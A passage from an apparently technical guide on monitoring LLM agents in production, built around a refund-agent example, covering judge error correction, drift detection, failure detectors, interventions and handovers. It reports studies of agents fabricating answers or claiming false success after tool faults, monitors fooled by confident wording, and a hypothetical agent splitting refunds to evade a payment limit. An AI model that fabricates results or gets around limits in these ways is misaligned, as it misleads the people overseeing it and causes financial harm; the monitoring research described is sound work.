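If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed success rate of 80% means a true rate of 0.75 / 0.85, or about 88%. The true rate is higher because the judge wrongly fails about 9% of all conversations and wrongly passes less than 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

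The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the sensitivity is actually 0.85, the same observed 80% means a true rate of 94%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises measuring the error rates by comparing the judge with experts on a separate set of trajectories drawn from different groups. A random sample of 200 conversations at an 88% success rate would include only about 24 failures for measuring specificity, so the shop can label extra conversations from risky groups and weight them as before. After that, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), it needs fewer human reviews in groups where the judge predicts human ratings well.

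The shop has to repeat this check when it changes the agent's model, because the judge may grade the new model's answers less accurately. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology exam questions, one of which was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected the grades using the same judge error rates for both models, the better model came out 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both margins of error excluded zero. The uncorrected grades were less wrong, putting it about 12 points behind.

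The correction made things worse because both judges graded the better model's answers much less accurately. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for one judge on that model, so it magnified small errors. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting margins of error were too wide to be useful.

Another method, PPI++, starts from human grades and uses the judge to adjust them. Suppose staff grade 300 random conversations and find that 86% succeeded. The judge passes 78% of the same conversations and 80% of a much larger sample. This suggests that the 300 were slightly harder than average, so PPI++ raises the human estimate to about 87%. PPI++ gives a poor judge less weight. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more efficient than the correction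 formula. In the biology test, PPI++ identified the better model but put that model's lead at 13 to 15 points. The test used exam questions rather than agent trajectories, so the errors may differ in size for agents.

The judge can also change while the agent stays the same, since it often runs on another company's model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly regrade a set of "anchors", items that people have already graded. A decline in the agent can't affect these old items, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

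Li tested this on simulated streams of assistant replies and summaries, replacing the judge with a different model partway through. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection took roughly 500 items. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 streams of each kind. A shop would also have to replace some anchors when its refund policy changed, because the human grades for those anchors would no longer be correct.

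### How many graded runs it takes to see a decline

Suppose the agent's true success rate falls from 88% to 85%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of graded runs needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.03² ≈ 2,000.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and detection chance. If grading were perfect, a shop with 200 requests a day would have to grade every request for ten days before the fall and ten days after it. With the judge described above, the shop would need to grade about 4,100 runs in each period, even if it knew the judge's error rates exactly. The judge's mistakes add noise and shrink the measured fall from three points to about 2.5.

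A weekly sample of 100 conversations has a margin of error of more than six points at this success rate, so it can't reliably show a three-point decline. Reading 100 trajectories closely is still a good way to find out what goes wrong, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using them for this.

A large drop in the success rate for one kind of request is much easier to detect if the shop tracks that kind separately. Suppose success on multi-parcel refunds, which make up 10% of requests, falls from 88% to 70%. The shop could detect this with about 80 graded multi-parcel refunds in each period. But the overall success rate would fall by only 1.8 points, which would take about 5,400 runs in each period to detect. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that tracked topics separately did. Tracking many groups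 creates more chances of a false alarm, though, so each group needs a stricter threshold.

### Control charts and alarms

Factories have long used control charts to check whether a process has changed. The shop can plot its weekly success rate with limits three standard errors above and below the normal rate, and investigate any week outside them. If it grades 400 conversations a week and the normal rate is 88%, the limits are about 83% and 93%. If the underlying rate drops to 85%, each week's result has only about a 15% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the shop would take almost seven weeks on average to detect the drop.

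A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from every run. To look for a fall from 88% to 85%, the shop follows these steps:

1. It starts with a total of zero.
2. After each failure, it adds ln(0.15 / 0.12), or 0.223.
3. After each success, it subtracts 0.035, because ln(0.85 / 0.88) is −0.035. If the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero.
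4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 5.

About 6.4 successes cancel one failure. At an 88% success rate there are 7.3 successes per failure, so the total tends to stay near zero, but at 85% there are only 5.7 and the total climbs. With a threshold of 5, the fall to 85% triggers an alarm after about 1,000 graded runs on average, while false alarms happen roughly once in 50,000 runs. A fall to 76% triggers one in fewer than 200. These figures assume that the shop knows the normal rate accurately and that failures are independent.

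*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test to monitor companies that host open-weight models. It shows that the time needed to detect a decline grows with the inverse square of the decline's size, so a decline half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every time a new grade arrives is not a safe alternative. The 5% false-alarm risk applies to a single planned test, and each repeat increases the overall risk. Li repeated such a test on a moving window of anchor grades in streams where nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the reply streams and 67% of the summary streams.

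Tests based on e-processes remain valid however often the shop checks the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes e-processes as measures of evidence that let a person stop at any time and for any reason. The shop's test works like a bet against the claim that the agent's success rate is still at least 88%. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 1.25 after each failure and by 0.966 after each success. If the claim is true, the bet has no expected profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

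If the success rate is 85% from the start, reaching $20 takes roughly 750 runs. But if the agent first works well for months, the stake shrinks to almost nothing and takes a long time to recover. A CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting at zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The CUSUM is probably the better choice for a shop that can investigate an occasional false alarm cheaply. An e-process is better when an alarm would lead to an expensive step such as withdrawing the agent.

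The normal rate may need updating. Xie, citing *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or face changing inputs. But if the baseline updates automatically, a slow decline can go unnoticed. If performance falls by half a point each month and the shop always compares it with the previous month, it could miss a six-point decline over a year.

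### Distinguishing a changed agent from changed work

An agent's success rate can fall because it is getting more of the requests it handles badly, even if the agent itself hasn't become worse. Suppose a shop's agent settles 95% of ordinary refunds and 60% of gift returns without a receipt. If gift returns rise from 5% of requests in November to 25% in December, overall success falls from 93% to 86%, even though the success rate for each kind of request is unchanged. The shop can check for this by weighting December's success rate for each kind by that kind's share of requests in November.

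That adjustment covers only differences the shop has recorded. To look for changes in the agent itself, the shop can also rerun a fixed benchmark at regular intervals, with the same model, prompt and scaffold that customers use.

| Fixed benchmark | Live success rate | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Different customers or requests, or a fault in a live tool that the test copy doesn't share |
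| Falls | Falls | A change in the model, prompt or scaffold |
| Falls | Steady | A change that affects requests rare in live use, or a fault in the benchmark |
| Steady | Steady | No large change in the work that both measure |

These explanations are likely but not proven, since the model and the customers can change at the same time. The shop also has to regrade its anchors, because a change in the judge can affect both results.

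Companies sometimes change models without announcing it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Companies can alter a hosted model through further training, a new system prompt or quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save resources (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

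*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer hosted models, every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token, and the study compared the model's probabilities for possible tokens over time. It detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 0.9 per endpoint per year at Nebius. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method can detect a change but not whether the agent does its work better or worse, so a detected change is a good reason to rerun the benchmark early. The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities.

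### A smaller benchmark for frequent use

Running a full benchmark frequently may be too slow or expensive. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this problem at Meta with an agent that answers questions about data. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They had 574 past runs from a 52-day period. They used the runs from the first 28 days to design smaller tests and the 287 later runs to check those tests.

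The most accurate method was adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. It uses a statistical model of how hard each question is and which abilities it tests, then predicts the results on the remaining questions. With 200 questions, its estimate differed from the full score by an average of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.79 points for a random set of 200 questions.

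She and Lin nevertheless deployed a simpler method. They ranked the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and chose the middle question from each. With 200 questions, this fixed subset had an average error of 1.40 points. Everyone could run the same questions in parallel, knew the workload in advance and could see which answers had changed since the previous run. Adaptive testing would have required the system to wait for answers before choosing more questions. Comparing answers to the same questions is probably worth the extra 0.4 points of error when looking for the cause of a decline.

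The subset also worked without adjustment on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points over 299 runs. A subset based on one day of past runs was almost as accurate as one based on four weeks, perhaps because the agent changed little during the study. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after important changes and running the full benchmark periodically.

They also tested caching, which reuses old results for questions that the agent almost always passes or fails. Even when caching still ran 69% of the questions, its average error was 1.54 points, larger than that of the fixed 200-question subset. Caching is particularly risky for detecting drift, because it skips questions on the assumption that their results won't change.

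The subset's average error is 1.40 points, but the error is larger in some runs, so the subset may miss a fall of that size. She and Lin did not measure how often it missed a regression or gave a false alarm. They tested how well the score on 200 questions predicts the score on 519, but not how well either score predicts success in users' actual work.

### Evidence from agents used for months

There is still little long-term evidence on how often agents fail in use. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in large production systems that ordinary measures missed. In one case, a customer-profile service began to time out, so the system used old or default values and wrongly approved some requests, while its logs showed no failures. Staff could find the problem only by comparing when the service was slow with when the decisions changed. The refund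 agent could fail in the same way if a slow order database returned an old delivery date.

These problems took days or weeks to find. In another case, a recommendation system increased clicks while users' long-term engagement declined. Pandey's examples are useful for deciding what to monitor, but they are one author's observations, and several concern recommendation or ranking systems rather than LLM agents. The paper also gives no failure rates, so readers can't use it to estimate how common each problem is.

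*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) tries to count such cases and classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. That percentage can't be applied to all failures, because silent ones enter public records only after somebody discovers them. The paper also defines AI systems so broadly that one of its main examples is the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999. Pandey helped label the incidents, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

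Wu followed a single production agent system. Its 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks passed during most of the silent failures. The best way to find these failures was for a person to use the product as a customer would, so Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to do this. A daily LLM observer also found real problems, but it had bugs and once reported that a complete text was cut off. The evidence comes from one system, but almost any team could spare 30 minutes a week for the same check.

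AI companies have much larger collections of live data, though the data show more about use than about reliability. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from users' trust and choice of tasks as well as from better models. The longest stretches then became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

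Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It distinguishes judged success, which is a model's rating based on the transcript, from verified success, which also requires firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions but verified success in only 15%. For users with intermediate or greater expertise, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. Many sessions leave nothing to verify, so much of the gap between the two measures may be due to missing evidence rather than failure. Managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, possibly because managers more often tell the agent that it has done what they wanted.

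The mix of tasks also changed during those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. A rise in overall success would therefore not show that the agent had become more reliable at the same tasks. Researchers can compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but sessions within each group may still become easier or harder. Anthropic also could not observe whether people later used the code or threw it away.

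### What live measurement cannot establish

Live measurement can show when the success rate changed, but without an A/B test it rarely shows why. If the success rate falls after the shop releases a new prompt during a sale, but the agent's score on a fixed benchmark stays steady, the prompt is less likely to be the cause. It could still be the cause, though, because it may fail only on the kinds of questions customers ask during sales.

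Some failures leave no sign in the log. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the return period has ended, the conversation may look like a correct refusal unless the grader checks the delivery date. The customer may never complain. In Anthropic's coding study, novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for other users. A shop that relies on complaints could miss failures among the customers who most need help. Grading a random sample of conversations finds some of these failures, but only if the grader has independent evidence of the right answer.

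Live data also can't show how the agent would perform on work that people no longer give it. Take the earlier example of an agent that fails on 1.6% of all requests but only 1% of ordinary refunds. If the shop starts sending all multi-parcel refunds to staff, the agent's failure rate falls to 1% even though the agent hasn't improved. The same can happen if customers with complicated cases ask for a person. The shop should therefore track the share of all refund requests that the agent handles, alongside its success rate. To find out whether a newer model could handle multi-parcel refunds, the shop has to test the model on them separately, for example in a shadow run while staff continue to make the real decisions.

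## Detecting failures during a run and making them safe

A shop can grade finished conversations to measure how often its refund agent fails, but by then the agent may have paid refunds it shouldn't have. Software can also monitor a run in progress and stop it, correct it or pass it to staff. To find out whether this makes failures safer, the shop has to measure more than the success rate.

### Measuring how safely an agent fails

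Five measures cover most of what a shop needs:

- The honest share is the share of failed runs in which the agent reports that it did not finish the job.
- Time to detection runs from the mistake to the moment when a person or program notices it.
- Harm before stopping is the damage done by then, such as the money paid out wrongly.
- The share reversed is the share of wrong actions that the shop manages to undo.
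- Needless stops are requests that the agent would have settled correctly if nothing had stopped it.

Suppose two refund agents each handle 1,000 requests for $40.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the request correctly | 850 | 850 |
| Stops at a real problem and tells staff | 100 | 20 |
| Stops although it could have settled the request | 30 | 10 |
| Pays wrongly but reports it, and the shop recovers the money | 15 | 20 |
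| Pays wrongly and reports success | 5 | 100 |

Both agents succeed 85% of the time, but agent A reports 97% of its failures and agent B only 33%. The shop recovers 15 of A's 20 wrong payments and 20 of B's 120, so it loses $200 with A and $4,000 with B. Agent A makes more work for staff, with 130 handovers compared with 30 for B. If each handover costs $4, the total cost is $720 with A and $4,120 with B.

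Time to detection can mislead if the shop averages it only over the failures it has found. If staff learn of B's 20 reported errors within an hour and never find the other 100, the average is still under an hour. The share of all failures found within a day is a better measure, though the shop needs a graded random sample to estimate it. Needless stops also take some effort to count, because a stopped run has no result. Staff who take over a request can record whether the agent's planned action was right.

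### How often agents hide a failure

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured what agents do when a tool fails. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and planned a fault for each of 2,100 runs. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded the run as correct, fabricated (the answer contained wrong or unsupported values) or an honest failure. The last column below is calculated from their results.

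| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Honest share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar success rates, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. The shares of failures counted as honest are somewhat inflated because they include runs that ended without any answer.

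How often agents fabricated depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool refused access to a file, agents fabricated in 15% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A refund agent could make the same mistake if a lookup returned only three of the five items in an order.

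Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as soon as it sees them and builds its answer on them. Their best evidence is an experiment that varied only what the tool returned, with the same task and the fault at the same point. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result and 16% when it returned a refusal. They also report that agents that retried a failing call three or more times rarely fabricated. This is weaker evidence, because partial data doesn't look like a failure, so runs with partial data mostly fall into the group with few retries.

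Newer models also report wrong data when an API fails without returning an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on a catalogue service that returned plausible but wrong counts. Without safeguards, the models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the faulty runs. The study also sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, and 11 returned a normal-looking answer to at least one.

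Silent failures also occur in coding, where tests can pass even though something important is missing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks. Its tasks came from security-focused collections, so this failure rate may not apply to ordinary programming.

### Detectors that read the conversation

The obvious way to find silent failures is to have an LLM judge read the trajectory. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested this on 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those they told the customer the job was done. These false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim without checking it.

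The study measured how well detectors could tell false successes from real ones. It used AUROC, the same measure as Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination score, on which chance is 0.5. Five judges with five different prompts reached at most 0.64, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. Confident closing messages swayed the judges, and they tended to rate a false success as more complete than a run in which the agent admitted failure. A simple program trained on the words and word pairs in the conversations reached 0.83 on new tasks.

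The study also compared how many false successes each method found when it could flag only a limited share of conversations for review.

| Share flagged | False successes found: program | False successes found: judge | Program's alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 69% |

This comparison exaggerates the program's advantage. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 5% of its conversations could have found only about 11% of the false successes. The program's results also seem to come from an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, and where the program's AUROC was 0.94. The program is still better, but the difference between 0.83 and 0.64 is a fairer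 measure of its advantage.

A shop would also have to train such a program on its own conversations. The program's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a version of it recovered to around 0.8. Rewriting honest failure messages in a confident style changed the verdicts of both judges and detectors in 20% to 25% of cases. A new prompt that makes the refund agent sound more cheerful could therefore weaken its monitor.

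### Comparing detectors with simple rules

A detector may score well without analyzing what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined detectors that name the step at which a run failed. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed customer-service runs, and no method the paper tested on those sets did better.

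The rule works because of how researchers label the runs. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, and by convention the label marks the point where it did. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for an action after which the correct steps could no longer lead to the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and on such failures the rule did little better than guessing. If the refund agent misreads the policy at step two and gives up at step nine, a detector that names step nine is scored as correct but doesn't help a programmer fix the misreading. Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the score of the best simple rule from every detector's score. On other data, some published detectors still clearly outscore the best simple rule.

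Simple features also detect failed runs fairly well. Failed runs tended to be longer, and the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72. The best single signal, which compares the model's internal activations with those from successful runs, reached 0.79, but companies that rent a model usually can't access its activations. A judge based on Mistral-24B scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance. These results come from a small Llama model that failed in 596 of 660 runs, so a stronger agent's failures may look different.

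False alarms are the bigger problem for an agent that rarely fails. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, Naagarajan and Streif calculate that 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% if 1% fail. For a shop with 10,000 conversations and 100 failures, the detector would catch about 63 failures and raise 990 false alarms. Staff could use it to decide which conversations to read first. If it interrupts the agent automatically, the result depends on how the interruption affects the 990 runs that were going well.

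### When interrupting a run does harm

Interrupting a run can rescue one that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Suppose the refund agent would fail on 20 of 100 requests without interruption. If a monitor's interruptions rescue a quarter of those 20 runs (five) but spoil 15% of the other 80 (12), the success rate falls from 80% to 73%.

In general, if p is the failure rate without interruptions, r the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes spoiled, the success rate changes by

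p · r − (1 − p) · d.

Interruptions therefore help only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In the example, the agent would have to fail on more than 37.5% of requests.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions triggered by a small model trained to predict failure, which had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks held back from training. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70%. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell by at least 30 percentage points, though that test had only 30 tasks.

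In every spoiled run, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps without the interruptions. One agent correctly gave "Gweilo" as a Cantonese slang word, then changed its answer to Chinese characters after three interruptions. Others kept searching until they ran out of steps. MiniMax gave no answer in 46% of its interrupted HotPotQA runs, compared with 3% normally. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting an agent during its first two steps.

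They conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough, but their predictor was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B would have failed 42 without interruptions, yet the predictor interrupted it at least three times on 78. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% with the predictor's interruptions, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random steps. The experiment is better evidence that a predictor with a high AUROC can still raise false alarms than that accurate alarms do harm. Still, they estimate that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added just four to eight points.

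Good advice can also cause a run to fail if the agent can't carry it out. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent solved without advice but failed with it. In nearly all of them, the advice was correct, but the agent didn't follow it properly.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without interruptions, to estimate three quantities before release: the failure rate (p), the share of failures that interruptions rescue (r) and the share of successes they spoil (d). In their pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so interruptions should raise the success rate, by an expected 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised it from 5.8% to 8.6%.

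A pilot this small can't measure all three rates well. The 56% seems to come from about 16 successful runs, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would fail only five of 50 tasks. Applying the formula to the pilot's own figures also gives the same answer as checking whether the pilot had more rescues than spoiled runs.

Some results would change even without interruptions. On HotPotQA, 18 of Qwen's 100 results differed between a normal and an interrupted run, but 8 tasks also gave different results in two normal runs. A pilot should therefore repeat the normal runs to see how much of r and d is due to chance.

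### Checks against records and arithmetic

A program that checks a specific fact raises fewer false alarms than a model that predicts failure. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used two such checks on agents that had to gather figures with tools and report a total. One recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received, and the other checked that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs. A statistical monitor of the agents' behaviour caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of successful runs.

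Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which made the test easier. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again without false alarms. With 127 successful runs in total, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

After an alarm, the software returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. Dubey also tried this without giving the agent any new information, to measure how much a second try helps by itself. That rescued 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45%. Adding the recalculated figures did no better, at 36%. Over 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any, so d in the formula was zero and any rescue was a gain.

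This is strong evidence for the method on this kind of task, but the test was narrow. The study has one author, the agents used small models, and the program could recalculate the answer. Retrying didn't help when the tool itself was broken, because the agent received the same bad result. In those cases, the monitor only ended the run sooner, stopping loops after ten steps instead of 30. This reduces time to detection and cost but doesn't resolve the customer's request.

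Kaynar and colleagues added a more general monitor to their agents. After a tool error, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step and could give advice. Before the final answer, a program checked whether the main figures appeared in the tool results and recalculated totals where it could. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once. Correct runs rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, so the share of failures without fabrication rose from 68% to 75%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than from verification.

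An earlier version of the monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking into code. With partial data, the final version reduced fabrication only from 38% to 32%. Partial data cause no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. An instruction never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data.

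A program can catch a fault that produces no error message by asking the tool further questions and checking that the answers are consistent. Suppose the refund agent asks how many December orders the shop refunded, but the database ignores the word "refunded" and counts all 500 December orders. The program then asks how many December orders the shop did not refund, and again gets 500. The two counts should add up to the total of 500, but they add up to 1,000. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* uses this check and compares different responses when the check fails.

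| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the tool is faulty |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and permit it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number from the agent | 1.7% |

These are averages over seven open-weight models. The agents often mentioned the warning and gave the wrong number anyway. For the GPT-5.6 models, withholding lowered the rate of wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

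Withholding answers makes failures safe, but it doesn't make the agent succeed more often. With the faulty tool, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while performance with a working tool stayed the same. If a quarter of tasks involved a fault, an agent that withholds answers would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of its answers wrong. Without withholding, it would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of its answers wrong. In another test with new kinds of fault, withholding cut wrong answers from 61% to 25% but also blocked about half of the correct ones.

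### Which results apply to which agents

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor in live use at Meta. It reads a coding agent's trajectory every few steps and adds advice if the agent seems to be looping, misusing tools or ignoring instructions. An LLM judge found that the agent recovered in 91% of runs with one intervention. But this figure has no comparison group, and the agent might have recovered from many of these problems without the advice.

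The 15-day A/B test did have a control group, and its effects were much smaller. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. These improvements were small but real, and they came from the work of thousands of developers. Nanda and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting code was correct more often.

| Study | What starts an intervention | Main result | Where to expect similar results |
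|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues | A model predicts failure | From 26 points lower on HotPotQA to 2.8 higher on ALFWorld | Agents that usually succeed, with a monitor that often raises false alarms |
| Dubey | A program finds a wrong total or a missing call | Success rose from 52% to 73% | Tasks where a program can check the answer and a retry is harmless |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A tool error, or figures missing from the tool results | Success rose from 46% to 56% | Tools that return structured data and clear errors |
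| Nanda and colleagues | A model recognises a known kind of misbehaviour | 4% fewer failed tool calls | Coding agents that can ignore unhelpful advice |

These results are compatible because they differ in how often the monitor is wrong and how much harm a false alarm does. The refund agent resembles Dubey's in some ways. A program can check each payment against the shop's records before the money moves, but it can't check in the same way whether the agent understood an angry message about a late parcel. If a model flags that conversation, that is a reasonable basis for putting it in a review queue but a poor one for interrupting the agent.

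A monitor can also vary its response with the risk. *AgentTether* (2026) intervenes more readily before destructive actions than while an agent is gathering information, and stops giving advice once the agent has made the expected corrections. For the refund agent, this would mean checking payments and leaving lookups alone.

### Handing over, undoing and restricting

Handing a request over to a person is worthwhile if the handover costs less than the expected cost of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a handover / cost of an error). If a handover costs the shop $4 and a wrong refund costs $40, the agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below 90%. The formula assumes that the agent can estimate this chance and that staff always decide correctly.

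Models differ greatly in when they hand a decision over to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or consult a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. With the $4 and $40 costs, GPT-5-mini would let through far too many errors. Telling it the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. The study used yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and gave the models the likely accuracy. A refund agent has to judge its own accuracy, and agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are wrong. A shop should therefore measure, on its own requests, the share of handovers that were unnecessary and the share of errors that the agent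 never handed over.

Undoing an action is harder than returning the agent to an earlier step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always cut back, from changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. It gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, known before the run, that depends on the tools involved. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool declare whether its effects can be undone, but doesn't test whether this makes agents safer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any kind of reversal in only 27 of 435 works. Reversal of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

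A shop can't rely on a tool's description to know whether it will get its money back. It can send wrong payments to its own test accounts and record how many it recovers, how long this takes and what it costs. It should also count repeated actions. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, software that sends every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 times for the safeguard that withholds results.

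Restricting what the agent can do prevents some of these failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied programs that stop an agent from making changes that would break a policy. These programs can raise the success rate as well as safety, because one wrong change can make a task impossible to finish. For example, an agent that cancels an order it should have exchanged may be unable to restore it.

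Restrictions can also stop useful work. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents encountered files they had no permission to read. When the researchers let the agents change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10% to 82%. In a real company, somebody may have locked the file for a good reason, so the higher success rate wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

The shop therefore has to track what a restriction blocks and whether the agent gets around it. Suppose a $200 limit blocks 50 payments a month, and staff find that 47 were legitimate and three were wrong, with the wrong ones averaging $300. At $4 per review, the limit costs $200 a month and prevents $900 in losses. If the agent starts splitting $300 refunds into two payments of $150, the number of blocked payments will fall but the risk will not, so the shop should apply the limit to the total paid per order.

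## Case reports of failures in use and in live tests

A case report describes a single failure, how people noticed it and what they changed afterwards. It can also show which checks missed the failure. The table lists four cases from products in use. Two concern agents, and the other two concern faults in a model or in the software that runs it, which can affect every agent built on the model.

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | Time until the fix |
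|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers from ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model | Users and OpenAI's staff | About five days |
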